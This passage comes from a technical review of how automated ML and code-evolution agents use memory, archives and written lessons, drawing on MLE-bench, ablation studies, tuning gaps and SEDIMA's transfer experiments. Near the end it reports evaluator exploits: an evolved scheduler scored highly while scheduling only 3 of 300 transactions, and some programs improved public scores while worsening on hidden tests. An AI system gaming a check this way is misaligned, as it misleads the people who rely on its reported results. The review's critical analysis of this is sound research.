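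Du and colleagues pair this learned memory with a fixed knowledge base that people compiled from open-source code and competition websites. It lists suitable models for each type of task, such as image classification, with brief advice on using them. The harness looks up entries by keyword and can show them to the proposer before the first draft.

MLEvolve's knowledge base is available in every competition, but MLEvolve does not update it with what happens there. The knowledge base is cross-problem memory, but its advice comes from human competitors. *Why Solve It Twice?* (Kim, Talebirad and Zaïane, 2026) compares such agents and classes MLEvolve's memory as per-task. It rates the agent's use of knowledge across tasks as partial, presumably because of the knowledge base.

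### The log in Karpathy's autoresearch

In Autoresearch, a small open-source project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published in 2026, an agent works without a search tree to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics processor. According to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, the agent can freely edit one file of about 630 lines, while a person writes its research instructions in another.

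The online lesson *Karpathy's Autoresearch* describes a loop in which the agent edits the file, saves the change in the version history, trains the model for five minutes and adds a row to a log. If the validation loss has improved, the agent keeps the change and continues from there. Otherwise it resets the file to the last version it kept. If a run crashes and the agent can't easily fix the problem, it logs "crash" and moves on.

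Garry's List shows a run with 83 experiments and 15 kept improvements. One improvement halved the amount of text the model processed in each step, which left time for more steps. The log is easy to read but records little about failures. After a reset, the active branch no longer contains the rejected code, so later experiments depend mainly on its short log entry. That entry may not show whether the idea was bad or the agent implemented it badly.

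Other projects with a similar loop record different amounts of information. The agent in *Agentic-imodels* (2026) stores each model's name, basic idea and scores in a table. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), each log entry must also include the motivation, support from the literature, the exact change and the computing budget. The agent must read this log at the start of every session. A log that includes reasons is probably more useful on another problem, because the reader can check whether the reasons still apply.

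It is unclear whether a tree is better than a simple log, even within a single problem. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) compares a successor of AIDE with six agents, including the original AIDE, AIRA and autoresearch, on 18 research tasks. The successor ranked first, but the gaps between the leading agents were small compared with the variation between runs.

### What could reach another task

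| | AIDE | MLEvolve | Autoresearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record of an attempt | Plan, code, output, analysis and score | Script and score, plus a searchable record of plan and outcome | A row in the log, plus the code of kept changes |
| What the next step sees | The chosen script and a summary of the tree | The chosen script and records that match the plan or error | The current file, its version history and the log |
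| What a new problem starts with | Fixed prompts | Fixed prompts and the knowledge base | Instructions that a person wrote |

As with AlphaEvolve, experience from one run reaches a new problem only if a person copies it across.

*The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) tested whether a new run could use lessons saved from an earlier one. The earlier run had reduced a small language model's loss to 0.969. A new run that began with its file of lessons started at a loss of 0.977, compared with about 0.998 for the default starting code, so it had almost three quarters of the earlier improvement from the outset. Both runs apparently worked on the same training problem, where a list of the best settings would be enough to produce this gain. The result therefore shows that written memory can be useful after a run ends, but not that the lessons would help with a different kind of model.

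### Why MLE-bench scores cannot show transfer

Most of these agents have published results on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024), a set of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent normally has 24 hours for each. It earns a bronze, silver or gold medal if its predictions would have placed high enough among the human entrants. In a competition with at least 1,000 teams, bronze requires a place in the top 10%. The main score is the percentage of attempts that earn any medal. MLE-bench Lite contains only the 22 easiest competitions, so it takes less compute to run.

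The benchmark treats the competitions as independent. Kim and colleagues point out that agents usually do too, clearing everything they have stored before each new task. AIRA-dojo starts each agent in a fresh workspace for the same reason. The score is therefore an average over first attempts. An agent that would learn a great deal from 74 competitions gets the same score as one that would learn nothing, provided they perform equally well from a fresh start.

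A high score is still evidence of what an agent can do with its model, its harness and a day of search. Some of that ability may come from the model's training data, which could include discussions of these competitions, as Toledo and colleagues acknowledge.

Transfer could be measured by running two copies of an agent through the same competitions, one that keeps its memory between competitions and one that is reset. Some agents on the leaderboard, including ML-Master 2.0 and Kim and colleagues' HASTE, already carry lessons between competitions, so their scores don't measure quite the same thing as those of agents that start each competition afresh.

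When OpenAI introduced the benchmark, AIDE with o1-preview performed best, winning medals in 16.9% of attempts. MLEvolve reached 65.3% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and only 12 hours per competition. Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark* ranks Disarray, an agent that combines four models, first with 77.8% overall and 90.9% on the 22 easiest competitions. Orze (2026) also reports medals in 20 of those 22 (90.9%), from a single run of each competition.

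Memory is only one of many possible reasons for this rise. Newer models are much better at writing code, and the computing environment also matters. When Toledo and colleagues ran their own version of AIDE in AIRA-dojo with the same model, its medal rate on MLE-bench Lite rose from 35.2% to 45.9%.

### Whether memory helps within a competition

Toledo and colleagues found that removing AIDE's summary of earlier attempts barely changed its medal rate. Changing the search policy while keeping AIDE's operators also made little difference. With the same greedy policy, replacing AIDE's operators with AIRA's raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. AIRA's operators gave the agent a narrower view of earlier ideas, but they also changed the prompts and encouraged longer reasoning, so the gain can't be attributed to memory alone.

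Later agents seem to depend more on what they store. MLEvolve won medals in 18 of the 22 Lite competitions, but in only 15 without its retrospective memory and knowledge base. *MARS* (2026) reports that its agent's performance drops drastically on the same 22 competitions without any memory.

*Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) describes Arbor, an agent that keeps its hypotheses in a tree and passes lessons from individual experiments up to the broader ideas they tested. The full agent won 18 medals, compared with 14 when a flat list replaced the tree and 12 when it kept the tree but not the lessons. This suggests that the written conclusions helped Arbor more than the record of which experiment came from which.

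The difference from AIDE may come from selection. AIDE's summary covers every attempt, relevant to the next step or not, whereas MLEvolve retrieves matching records and Arbor condenses results into lessons. MARS compares versions of the code to find which change caused a gain, and without that comparison its agent often drew overly general lessons from noisy logs. Newer models may also make better use of notes, and these experiments don't separate the two explanations.

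The sizes of the effects are uncertain too. One medal on MLE-bench Lite changes the medal rate by 4.5 percentage points, and Toledo and colleagues recommend at least ten runs per competition because the ranking of agents can change with fewer. The medal rates in the MLEvolve and Arbor ablations correspond to whole numbers of competitions, which suggests one run per competition.

Du and colleagues also tested MLEvolve on nine competitions with each of the two parts of its memory removed in turn. The full system won six medals. It won four without the records it had gathered during the run, and four without the knowledge base of advice that people had compiled beforehand. On this small sample, removing either part reduced the medal count equally.

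Whatever an agent stores, it learns from validation scores, which can mislead it. Over 24 hours, the medal rate implied by AIDE's validation scores kept rising, while its actual rate on the hidden test data levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues calculated that choosing the final script by its test score would have raised their agents' medal rates by roughly 9 to 12 percentage points. Some of the improvements in the tree were therefore probably due to luck. A memory that turns each higher score into a lesson would include some lessons based on lucky results, which the agent could then follow for the rest of the run.

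## Finding where the gains within a run come from

A system's best score can rise during a run even if the system learns nothing. Suppose each attempt is an independent draw whose score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of N attempts is below x only if all N are, which has probability x^N, so the expected best score is N/(N+1). This expected best is 0.50 after one attempt, 0.91 after ten and 0.99 after 100, although the hundredth attempt is no better on average than the first.

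The log of a run that only sampled independently from the same proposer would also look like a series of discoveries. Attempt n sets a new record with probability 1/n, so 100 attempts produce about five records on average, about three of them in the first ten attempts. Such sampling could produce a rise much like the one from 2.541 to 2.63 in the invented circle-packing run. Finding out whether the archive helped therefore requires comparing that run with repeated sampling from its proposer.

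### Removing the archive

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with reduced versions of it on kissing numbers and faster matrix multiplication. Their "No evolution" version gives the proposer the same initial program every time, so earlier attempts can't influence later ones. A second version leaves out the background information in the prompt. For matrix multiplication only, they also tried switching off prompt evolution, limiting changes to one part of the code, and using a single small model as the proposer. Over three runs of each version, every change made the results clearly worse.

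The archive therefore contributed to the gains, but so did a stronger proposer and background information about the problem, neither of which AlphaEvolve learned during the run. AlphaEvolve had set records on both tasks, so they were more likely than other tasks to show that its parts matter.

*CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system that, on every problem in its test set, did better on average than repeated prompting with the same starting solution. A simpler evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the system at packing 26 circles.

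*DeltaEvolve* (2026) examines what the proposer gets from the archive. When the harness showed it randomly chosen past programs instead of the best ones, performance collapsed, even though the prompt still included their scores. Hiding the scores but keeping the best programs made little difference. The proposer apparently improves by building on good code and hardly needs the scores.

### What changes in the code during a run

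Another way to find the source of a gain is to read the programs. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) published EvoTrace, a collection of 121 complete runs from May 2026. The runs lasted 100 iterations each and come from four systems with five proposers, on six mathematical tasks and ten programming contest problems. A companion package, EvoReplay, can restart a run's search from any recorded point, with the original prompt or a changed one.

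About 30% of the lines that the proposers added had been deleted earlier in the same lineage. In one run, a program's cooling rate (a setting that controls how quickly a search becomes less random) went from 0.99992 to 0.99988 and back within five iterations, and later the same value disappeared and returned again. The share of such lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs. According to the paper's appendix, the 30% figure also counts lines that return with a different number and changes to comments or spacing, so the share of exact repeats is probably lower. Even so, much of the search redid discarded work. The recorded history contains the deletions, but the proposer usually doesn't see them. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing it the lines already deleted from its parent program.

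Lineages were also short, with the final best program typically six edits from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the contest problems. Most of the roughly 100 programs in a run were therefore on branches that did not lead to the final best program. Those programs can still be useful if the proposer receives them as examples.

A language model sorted the edits into nine types, and its labels exactly matched a human's on about three quarters of a sample of 200. Changing numerical settings was the most common type, but the edits most likely to raise the score were rarer. The odds of a gain were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed an outside software library, and 1.55 times as high for edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm. In one run, the proposer made a large gain by rewriting a program to use two numerical optimisation libraries. It presumably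 knew those libraries from its training, in which case the run only provided an occasion to use them.

EvoReplay also tests whether a breakthrough was a lucky draw. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments when a run reached a new best score and sent each prompt to a model ten more times. The replays almost never reproduced the original program, but they usually ran, and their median score was 0.76 of the original. Pelleriti and colleagues conclude that the gain is broadly reproducible from the same prompt. That seems too generous, because the parent program in the prompt often already has most of the score. In the circle example, 0.76 of 2.63 is 2.00, which is worse than the plain grid from attempt 1. Some breakthroughs replayed almost perfectly, including one in circle packing that scored about 1.00 of the original. In such cases the prompt, including its past programs, probably mattered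 more than luck.

### The tuning gap

Since so many edits only change numbers, ordinary tuning might produce the same gains more cheaply. Pelleriti and colleagues treat a program as a structure s with a set of adjustable numbers θ, such as step sizes and the number of restarts. They take a structure s₀ from partway through a run, keep it fixed and look for the best numbers:

f_tuned(s₀) = max over θ of f(s₀(θ)).

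Here f is the evaluator's score. The tuning gap is the final best score of the run minus this tuned score:

Δ(s₀) = f_final − f_tuned(s₀).

A large positive gap means the later part of the run found something that tuning the earlier program could not. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning would have done at least as well.

Suppose the optimiser from attempt 31 of the circle run scores 2.598, and tuning its step size, stopping threshold and number of iterations raises that to 2.624. The run's final best score is 2.630, so the tuning gap is 0.006. The run gained 0.032 after attempt 31, and tuning alone reproduces 0.026 of that, or about 80%.

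In the experiments, a language model picked up to eight adjustable numbers in each program and suggested a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to try, then had 24 evaluations to find good values. This improved 22 of 36 programs taken from the middle of runs. In 15 cases, Pelleriti and colleagues compared the tuned program with the best program at the end of its run, and the tuned program matched or beat it in 13. The most extreme case was a version of the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points placed so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The run reached 0.521 in 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of it reached 0.886, a gap of −0.365.

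This is strong evidence that late progress on these mathematical tasks is often just tuning. It doesn't cover the early part of a run, because the search had already produced the program that the tuner started from. The measured gap also depends on which numbers the code exposes. The true gap could be smaller than measured, because 24 evaluations may not find the best settings.

### Thirty harnesses compared

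If the way a harness uses its archive is a general research skill, some harnesses should do better than others across many problems. Gupta, Lei and colleagues tested this in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (July 2026), using more than 3.1 million model calls. They compared 30 harnesses on 12 model-problem pairs, giving every harness the same number of calls within a pair.

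Gupta and colleagues started with a baseline that always edits the best program found so far. With the smaller models, it writes 16 new versions, keeps the best program overall, and repeats this 100 times. They then added features one at a time until they had rebuilt OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, and the PUCT-based search in TTT-Discover.

Each harness ran five times per combination, and its best result was compared with the best of five baseline runs, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100. The most successful harness picks a random earlier program as the parent 20% of the time and otherwise behaves like the baseline. It had a 91% chance of beating the baseline on at least seven of the 12 combinations. The full OpenEvolve recipe had a 3% chance, the lowest of any harness.

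Even the 91% is weak evidence. Its p-value was 0.023, but in 30 tests of useless features, we would expect one or two to fall below 0.05 by luck. After correction for the number of tests, the p-value was 0.678, and no harness was significantly better than the baseline overall. Choosing parents from a larger set of top programs, without other changes, produced no significant gain on any single combination. UCT and PUCT helped on some combinations, especially on the Heilbronn problem, but not consistently.

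The study covers only three mathematical tasks. Its models have between 3 and 120 billion parameters, and stronger models might make better use of a complex archive. Five runs per harness may also be too few to detect a modest advantage. The most important limitation is that the baseline builds on its own best program instead of sampling independently. The study therefore shows that elaborate archives added little to this simple form of memory, but not whether the simple form itself helps.

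Gupta and colleagues also found that a run's score at the halfway point predicts its final score well, with a rank correlation above 0.70 in 11 of the 12 combinations. Independent draws would also produce a correlation, because the best score so far never falls and the best draw has a 50% chance of being in the first half. The correlation is still useful for deciding which runs to stop. Starting 12 partial runs with different harnesses and gradually dropping the weakest gave an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five full baseline runs at the same cost.

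*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Oved, Pony and colleagues at IBM Research, 2026) goes further and argues that archives can be replaced entirely by sampling edits to the best verified solution.

### Independent sampling at equal cost

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared two baselines with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system. One baseline samples programs independently. The other generates a batch of programs, shows the proposer a random selection of those that ran, regardless of score, and then generates the next batch. They tested all three methods on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 for each method on each problem.

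Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and the batch method did so on six. Because of the cost, ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so small differences mean little. On ten Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench, the batch method matched or beat AIDE on six, while independent sampling did so on only two. Building on earlier attempts seems to help more in those competitions than on the nine problems, but selecting those attempts by score appears unnecessary.

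That is hard to reconcile with the collapse that *DeltaEvolve* reports for random past programs. The results may differ because Gideoni and colleagues drew their examples from the latest batch, which already reflects earlier improvements, while the *DeltaEvolve* experiment drew from the whole history. Gideoni and colleagues also used a strong proposer, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The set-up made a bigger difference than the search method. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes hints, such as using circles of different sizes and treating corners and edges separately. It reached its published result in three of three runs with those hints and in one of three with a minimal prompt. On the uncertainty inequality problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve had improved the best value from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem, and all three methods then reached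 0.3482. The gain from this human reformulation was about 20 times as large as AlphaEvolve's.

Comparisons of search methods also depend on whether compute is measured in attempts or tokens. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (October 2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues measured how much text the model reads and writes per attempt. An attempt by an evolutionary system took 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, because the prompt includes the current program and part of the archive, while an independent sample took 4,000 to 6,000. A comparison with equal numbers of attempts therefore gives the evolutionary system nearly six times the compute on average.

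Oved and colleagues compared OpenEvolve, EvoX (which changes its selection rule during a run) and AdaEvolve (which adapts how much it explores) on five tasks. They ran each system 40 times per task, with 200 iterations per run, and drew 8,000 independent samples per task. They used GPT-5 mini for every task and repeated each task with a second model. The table gives the best score from evolution divided by the best score from sampling, at equal token cost, as a range over the three systems.

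| Task | GPT-5 mini | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Planning data transfers between clouds | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling database transactions | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Scheduling requests to language models | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

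With GPT-5 mini, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases, and its only large margins were on the Heilbronn problem, where editing a good program keeps improving it for a long time. On circle packing, a fresh attempt is almost as good as an edit and much cheaper. The margin also depends on the model. Planning data transfers was a near tie with GPT-5 mini, but the margin was more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

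These margins probably understate evolution's advantage, because the comparison ended when the sampling pool ran out. Evolution had used only about a fifth of its recorded attempts by then, and its scores were still rising while those from sampling had almost levelled off. Search with an archive therefore beats repeated sampling on some tasks, sometimes by a lot, and someone who read only the GPT-5 mini results would underestimate it.

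AdaEvolve seemed to beat sampling by a factor of 5.06 at scheduling transactions, but the evaluator had accepted a best program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions. Excluding such programs reduced the ratio to 1.02, which is almost no gain. Because the harness keeps selecting and copying high-scoring programs, an archive accumulates exploits as readily as good ideas. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs were all the same exploit.

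EvoTrace contains a milder version of this problem. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on hidden tests, two of the four systems had become worse on at least 30% of the problems they were scored on, even though their public scores had improved.

A single run is also a poor guide to a system. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, September 2026) used the same design to compare one run with the best of 40. On the data-transfer task, EvoX was the worst of the three systems with one run and the best with 40. On circle packing, its expected score rose from 2.614 for one run to 2.636 for the best of 40. The runs had no access to each other's archives, so the 0.022 gain came from resampling whole runs. Extending a run often stopped helping after a point. For EvoX on the task of scheduling requests to language models, the best way to use the budget was 32 runs of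 60 iterations, although each run could have continued to 200.

### When an agent directs the search

All these harnesses follow rules that people wrote before the run. In *AgentDiscover*, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026) instead let a coding agent direct the search. The agent decides which past attempts to look up in a database of ideas, candidates and lessons. It can also write tools and run its own experiments before it submits a candidate. When it gets stuck or its context becomes too expensive, it records a lesson and stops. A new session then starts with an empty context and the same database.

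This worked better than fixed harnesses at the same cost. In one test, every system used Claude Opus 5 to speed up a program on a simulated processor. AgentDiscover reduced the program to 1,016 cycles for $25, while the best fixed harness, EvoX, reached 1,098 cycles for $118. On 11 mathematical and systems tasks, AgentDiscover matched or beat every other system. Most of these results come from single runs, but in repeated runs on nine tasks, AgentDiscover had the best average on each.

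The study of 30 harnesses may therefore say more about fixed rules with weaker models than about search in general. But AgentDiscover's advantage can't be credited to its memory alone, because the agent also plans over many steps and tests ideas before submitting them. Farahbakhsh and colleagues tested parts of the memory separately:

- **Database or files:** They replayed eight sessions with the same history stored in plain files. Before submitting its first candidate, the agent needed 1.4 times as many model calls and read 1.3 times as many tokens. The database made reading the history cheaper, which doesn't show that it led to better ideas.
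- **Starting a new session:** After more than five candidates without progress, a new session made an improvement more likely. Clearing the agent's context seems to free it from its earlier reasoning. The agent normally chooses when to stop, though, so the stalls that ended in a reset may differ from the others.
- **Advice from earlier sessions:** A second agent read the records of past sessions and wrote advice for the next one. The researchers copied unfinished runs at 15 points and gave only the copies this advice. Within two candidates, the new session beat the previous best in 73% of the copies, compared with 33% of the originals.

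The advice experiment gives the clearest evidence, because each copy and its original started from the same state. After two further sessions, the copy with advice was ahead in ten cases, level in two and behind in three. But the advice came from Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5, which did the searching. Some of the benefit may have come from Opus's own knowledge of scheduling rather than from the record of the run. Having Opus give advice without seeing the record would separate these two effects.

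### Dividing up a gain

Together, these methods can divide the gain from a run into four parts. The set-up, including the model, background information, starting program and evaluator, has to stay the same throughout. Before comparing scores, researchers should also check that the best programs really solve the problem.

1. **Resampling:** Draw independent programs until they have cost as many tokens as the full run. In circle packing an evolutionary attempt cost about 4.6 times as much as an independent sample, so a run of 100 attempts should face about 460 samples.
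2. **Tuning:** Take the best of these samples and tune its numbers, for example with 24 evaluations.
3. **New structure:** Run a simple search that only edits its current best program, at the same token cost. Tune the result.
4. **Use of the archive:** Run the full system and tune its best program as well. Any further gain comes from the rest of the archive and the rules for using it.

The table applies this to the circle run, with invented scores that stand for averages over many runs.

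| Version | Score | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 2.541 | | |
| Best of 460 independent samples | 2.605 | 0.064 | Resampling |
| The same program after tuning | 2.617 | 0.012 | Tuning |
| Editing only the current best, then tuning | 2.626 | 0.009 | New structure |
| Full system, then tuning | 2.630 | 0.004 | Use of the archive |

Here resampling explains 72% of the total gain of 0.089, and the archive about 4%. "New structure" means structure that the independent samples didn't contain. If one of the 460 samples already used an optimiser with random restarts, the proposer could produce that idea without the search, so the idea isn't credited to the run. The simple search also keeps one program in memory, so counting every kind of within-run memory means adding the last two gains together, which gives 0.013. The split also depends somewhat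 on the order of the steps, because an archive might help most with a structure that only a long search can reach.

Measuring the small shares takes many runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 50 runs of each version are needed for a difference of 0.004 between their averages to be two standard errors from zero. At OpenEvolve's token use per attempt on circle packing, 50 runs of 100 attempts use about 114 million tokens.

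A team that has only the records of a finished run can still do part of this. It can add up the tokens in its logs, use the same number of tokens to generate independent samples, and tune one program from the middle of the run, which takes one model call and 24 evaluations. If the samples or the tuned program match the final score, the team does not need the archive to explain that score.

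## Carrying written lessons to new problems

Even if the archive contributes little to a run's final score, it may contain something useful for the next problem. If many random starts beat a single start in the circle packing problem, that is worth knowing before starting the scheduling problem, even if repeated sampling would have found it too. Several systems therefore store such lessons as text and add them to later prompts, without changing the model's weights.

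A written lesson carried to a new problem may contain a reusable solution, a programming technique, a fact about the domain or a better way to choose experiments. Any of these can raise a score, but only the last would be evidence of research judgment.

### How SEDIMA turns attempts into lessons

SEDIMA connects to an existing harness at two points. It writes to its memory after each evaluation and reads from it before each new attempt, while the harness goes on choosing parents as before. Abaskohi and colleagues attached it to both OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. It works in five steps:

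1. After an evaluation, SEDIMA stores a raw trace with the step number, the scores of the parent and the new program, and the evaluator's report.
2. A language model condenses the trace into an insight, one or two sentences about the type of change and its effect. Its instructions forbid names from the code, so that the insight isn't tied to one program. For the first evaluation of a problem, the model describes the main bottleneck instead.
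3. An embedding model turns the insight into a vector, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. The insight joins the nearest cluster if their cosine similarity is at least 0.8, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Otherwise it starts a new cluster.
4. Before the next attempt, SEDIMA embeds a description of the current program and its weaknesses. It finds up to three clusters with a similarity of at least 0.6 and takes up to three insights from each.
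5. A language model reads these insights, with up to two raw traces for each, and writes three recommendations for the proposer's prompt. If no cluster is similar enough, the prompt stays as it was.

The vector that represents a cluster is a weighted average of its members. Insight i has a centrality sᵢ, which is its average similarity to the other members, and its weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ), with τ = 0.1.

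If three insights have centralities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.80, their weights are 0.46, 0.37 and 0.17. The most typical insight therefore has the most influence on which queries match the cluster. The weights do not depend on how much each insight raised the score, so a common but weak insight can receive more weight than a rare and valuable one.

### One lesson from circles to jobs

Suppose that in the invented circle run, attempt 58 replaces the optimiser's single starting layout with 200 random ones and refines only the best ten, raising the score from 2.598 to 2.621. The raw trace contains both scores and a report that the earlier program kept stopping at the same layout. The insight might be that when a single start gets stuck, trying many random starts and refining the most promising gives a clear gain. It joins a cluster of insights about restarts.

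The scheduling run starts with a program that assigns the longest jobs first and then moves single jobs between machines. It stops improving by attempt 9. SEDIMA's query describes a local search over job assignments that always ends at the same finishing time, and its similarity to the restart cluster is, say, 0.68. The model then recommends starting from many random job orders, refining only the best few, and swapping pairs of jobs when single moves fail. The advice to restart and refine comes from the circle problem. The advice to swap pairs probably comes from the model's existing knowledge of scheduling, and the prompt doesn't distinguish the two.

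Another cluster contains the lesson about adjusting all the circles slightly at once, which doesn't apply to scheduling. If the query mentioned changing many assignments together, this cluster might also pass the threshold, and the proposer could waste several attempts trying to apply the lesson.

In the successful case, a programming technique carried over from one problem to the other. The memory still does not help the proposer decide which of two untested ideas to try next. It is unlikely to do so, because the instructions for writing an insight about a change require only the type of change and its measured effect.

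A real example from Abaskohi and colleagues is similar. The task was to decide which facilities to open and which customers each should serve. A lesson from an earlier scheduling task suggested replacing the solver CBC with CP-SAT, which is better suited to yes-or-no decisions. The program's speed rose from 2.36 to 3.99 times that of the reference version. However, the new program also stops after 30 seconds and accepts any valid solution found by then, while the old one had to prove its solution was optimal. Abaskohi and colleagues acknowledge that this weaker requirement may explain part of the gain.

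### Where SEDIMA's gains come from

Abaskohi and colleagues tested SEDIMA on AlgoTune, where a program must reproduce the output of a numerical routine in less time, and on ten optimisation contests from ALE-Bench. They filled the memory with lessons from other problems. They then compared SEDIMA with the plain harness, using five models and two harnesses on both benchmarks. SEDIMA did better in all 20 comparisons, by an average of 5.5% on AlgoTune and 6.6% on ALE-Bench. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of any one gain is uncertain. The consistency of the gains is better evidence that SEDIMA helps, although the comparisons share test problems and so aren't fully independent.

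A second experiment varied what the memory contained at the start:

| Memory at the start | AlgoTune (average speed-up) | ALE-Bench (average score) |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1.67 | 1113.7 |
| Lessons from the same benchmark | 1.75 | 1187.8 |
| Lessons from the other benchmark | 1.70 | 1146.5 |

Lessons from the other benchmark produced about 40% as much gain as lessons from the same benchmark. This result is more interesting for transfer because problems within one benchmark can be closely related. For example, AlgoTune has separate tasks for real and complex eigenvalues. The two benchmarks differ more, though both reward efficient code and techniques such as caching are useful in either.

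The run with an empty memory still writes lessons and retrieves them as it goes, so the comparison should isolate what earlier runs contributed. But the "empty" scores may come from the plain harness, without SEDIMA. In the main results, the two harnesses without SEDIMA average 1094.3 and 1133.1 on ALE-Bench, and the mean of those figures is 1113.7, exactly the score for an empty memory. The score for same-benchmark lessons is likewise the mean of the two main results with SEDIMA, and the AlgoTune figures match in the same way. Yet Abaskohi and colleagues describe the memory experiment as an average of three repeats, while the main results are single runs. Unless the matches are a coincidence, the gains may also include whatever the memory learned within the run.

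Extra text in a prompt can help even if it is irrelevant, perhaps by making the proposals more varied. To test this, Abaskohi and colleagues retrieved lessons at random, a control similar to shuffling insight cards between tasks. On 20 AlgoTune tasks, the score was 1.61 with no memory, 1.62 with random lessons and 1.69 with normal retrieval. On ALE-Bench, the corresponding scores were 1094.3, 1102.6 and 1173.6. Almost nine-tenths of the gain from memory on each benchmark therefore depended on retrieving relevant lessons.

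The budget of 100 attempts doesn't count the model calls that SEDIMA adds. An attempt normally takes one call to the proposer. SEDIMA can add two more, one to write the recommendations and one to turn the result into an insight. With GPT-5.4, it passed the plain harness's best AlgoTune score at step 55, while the plain harness needed 78 steps to reach that score. SEDIMA therefore used 29.5% fewer attempts but up to 165 model calls instead of 78. The random-retrieval control presumably makes the same extra calls, so they can't explain the whole gain. But the experiments don't show whether SEDIMA would beat a plain harness that spent the same money on more attempts.

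### Flat or layered memory

Clustering insights, as SEDIMA does, is one way to organise a growing store. When SEDIMA retrieved from a flat list instead, its ALE-Bench score fell from 1173.6 to 1138.9, which was still well above its score with no memory.

HASTE, the agent that Kim and colleagues built for Kaggle competitions, organises lessons by how widely they apply. Five of its 159 lessons are global, 46 each cover one domain (text, tables or images), and 108 each apply to a single competition. After each competition, the agent writes two to five lessons about what worked and what failed. A coordinating model may promote up to half of the new lessons to a broader layer, after removing competition names and exact scores. When two lessons conflict, it keeps both and adds the conditions under which each holds.

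With Claude Sonnet 4.6, HASTE won medals in 9 of the 22 MLE-bench Lite competitions on its first attempts. After it retried the 13 it had failed, with more lessons, the total rose to 17. The lessons probably account for only part of this rise. Because HASTE did not retry its successes, luck could only raise the total. If each retry had a 30% chance of a medal without any lessons, about four of the eight extra medals would have come anyway. Kim and colleagues withheld each competition's own notes from its retry, but a lesson from the failed attempt could still reach the retry through the domain layer if the coordinating model had promoted it. One bias instead understates the lessons' effect, since the store already contained between 5 and 59 lessons during the "cold" first attempts.

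A better-controlled test used the same 159 lessons on eight competitions and changed only which lessons the agent saw. HASTE won eight medals when it loaded the layers that matched the competition. It won five with all 159 lessons and five with none, but used twice as many output tokens with all of them. Irrelevant lessons apparently cancelled the benefit of relevant ones. In a competition about toxic comments, the agent with all the lessons kept trying a large text model that ran out of memory. That agent scored 0.981, while the one without lessons used simpler models and scored 0.985.

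The layered version also loaded notes from earlier work on the same competition, so this test doesn't measure transfer alone. One of its largest advantages was in recognising bird calls, where it scored 0.964, compared with 0.832 without lessons. The store has no audio layer, so the notes most specific to bird calls came from the agent's own earlier attempts at them. Each condition had only one run per competition. Kim and colleagues count a competition on retinal photographs among the eight that the lessons turned into medals, but the agent without lessons won gold in it.

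*Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes ML-Master 2.0, which divides its memory into three layers by how long information stays useful. The first layer holds the current plan, code and output. The second holds conclusions from completed phases, for example that a certain feature is harmful. The third, called prior wisdom, holds model templates, data preparation steps and reliable settings from earlier tasks, and is the only layer available to a new task.

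The agent won medals in 56.44% of its attempts on the full MLE-bench, up from about 29% for its predecessor. Since two of the three layers work only within a competition, this figure can't be credited to transfer.

### Code or stated knowledge

The most direct form of transfer is reusing a whole program. DrugSAGE does this for models that predict the properties of drug molecules, such as toxicity and solubility. In *DRUGSAGE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) let it gather experience on the 16 smallest of 22 datasets, each with fewer than 5,000 training examples, then tested it on the six largest and on 11 datasets from another collection. In its zero-search mode, DrugSAGE looks for earlier tasks with a similar prediction type and metric, and ranks them by dataset size and the wording of the description. It takes the best program from the closest task and trains it on the new data.

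This mode averaged 0.935 on a scale where 0 is the worst result on each task and 1 is the best. It beat agents that searched for 20 steps on each new task without memory of earlier ones. The method works because these tasks are so alike. Every program takes a molecule and predicts a label or a number, so a program for one task runs on another almost unchanged. The circle-packing program, by contrast, could not run on a scheduling problem because it does not accept a list of jobs as input.

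Zhang and colleagues also removed the most similar source tasks for three targets concerning enzymes that break down drugs. Scores fell by 0.02 to 0.05, so most of the performance didn't depend on having a very similar source task. They describe the remaining scores as close to the best on a public leaderboard, but those scores are 0.02 to 0.06 below the leaderboard figures in the paper's main results.

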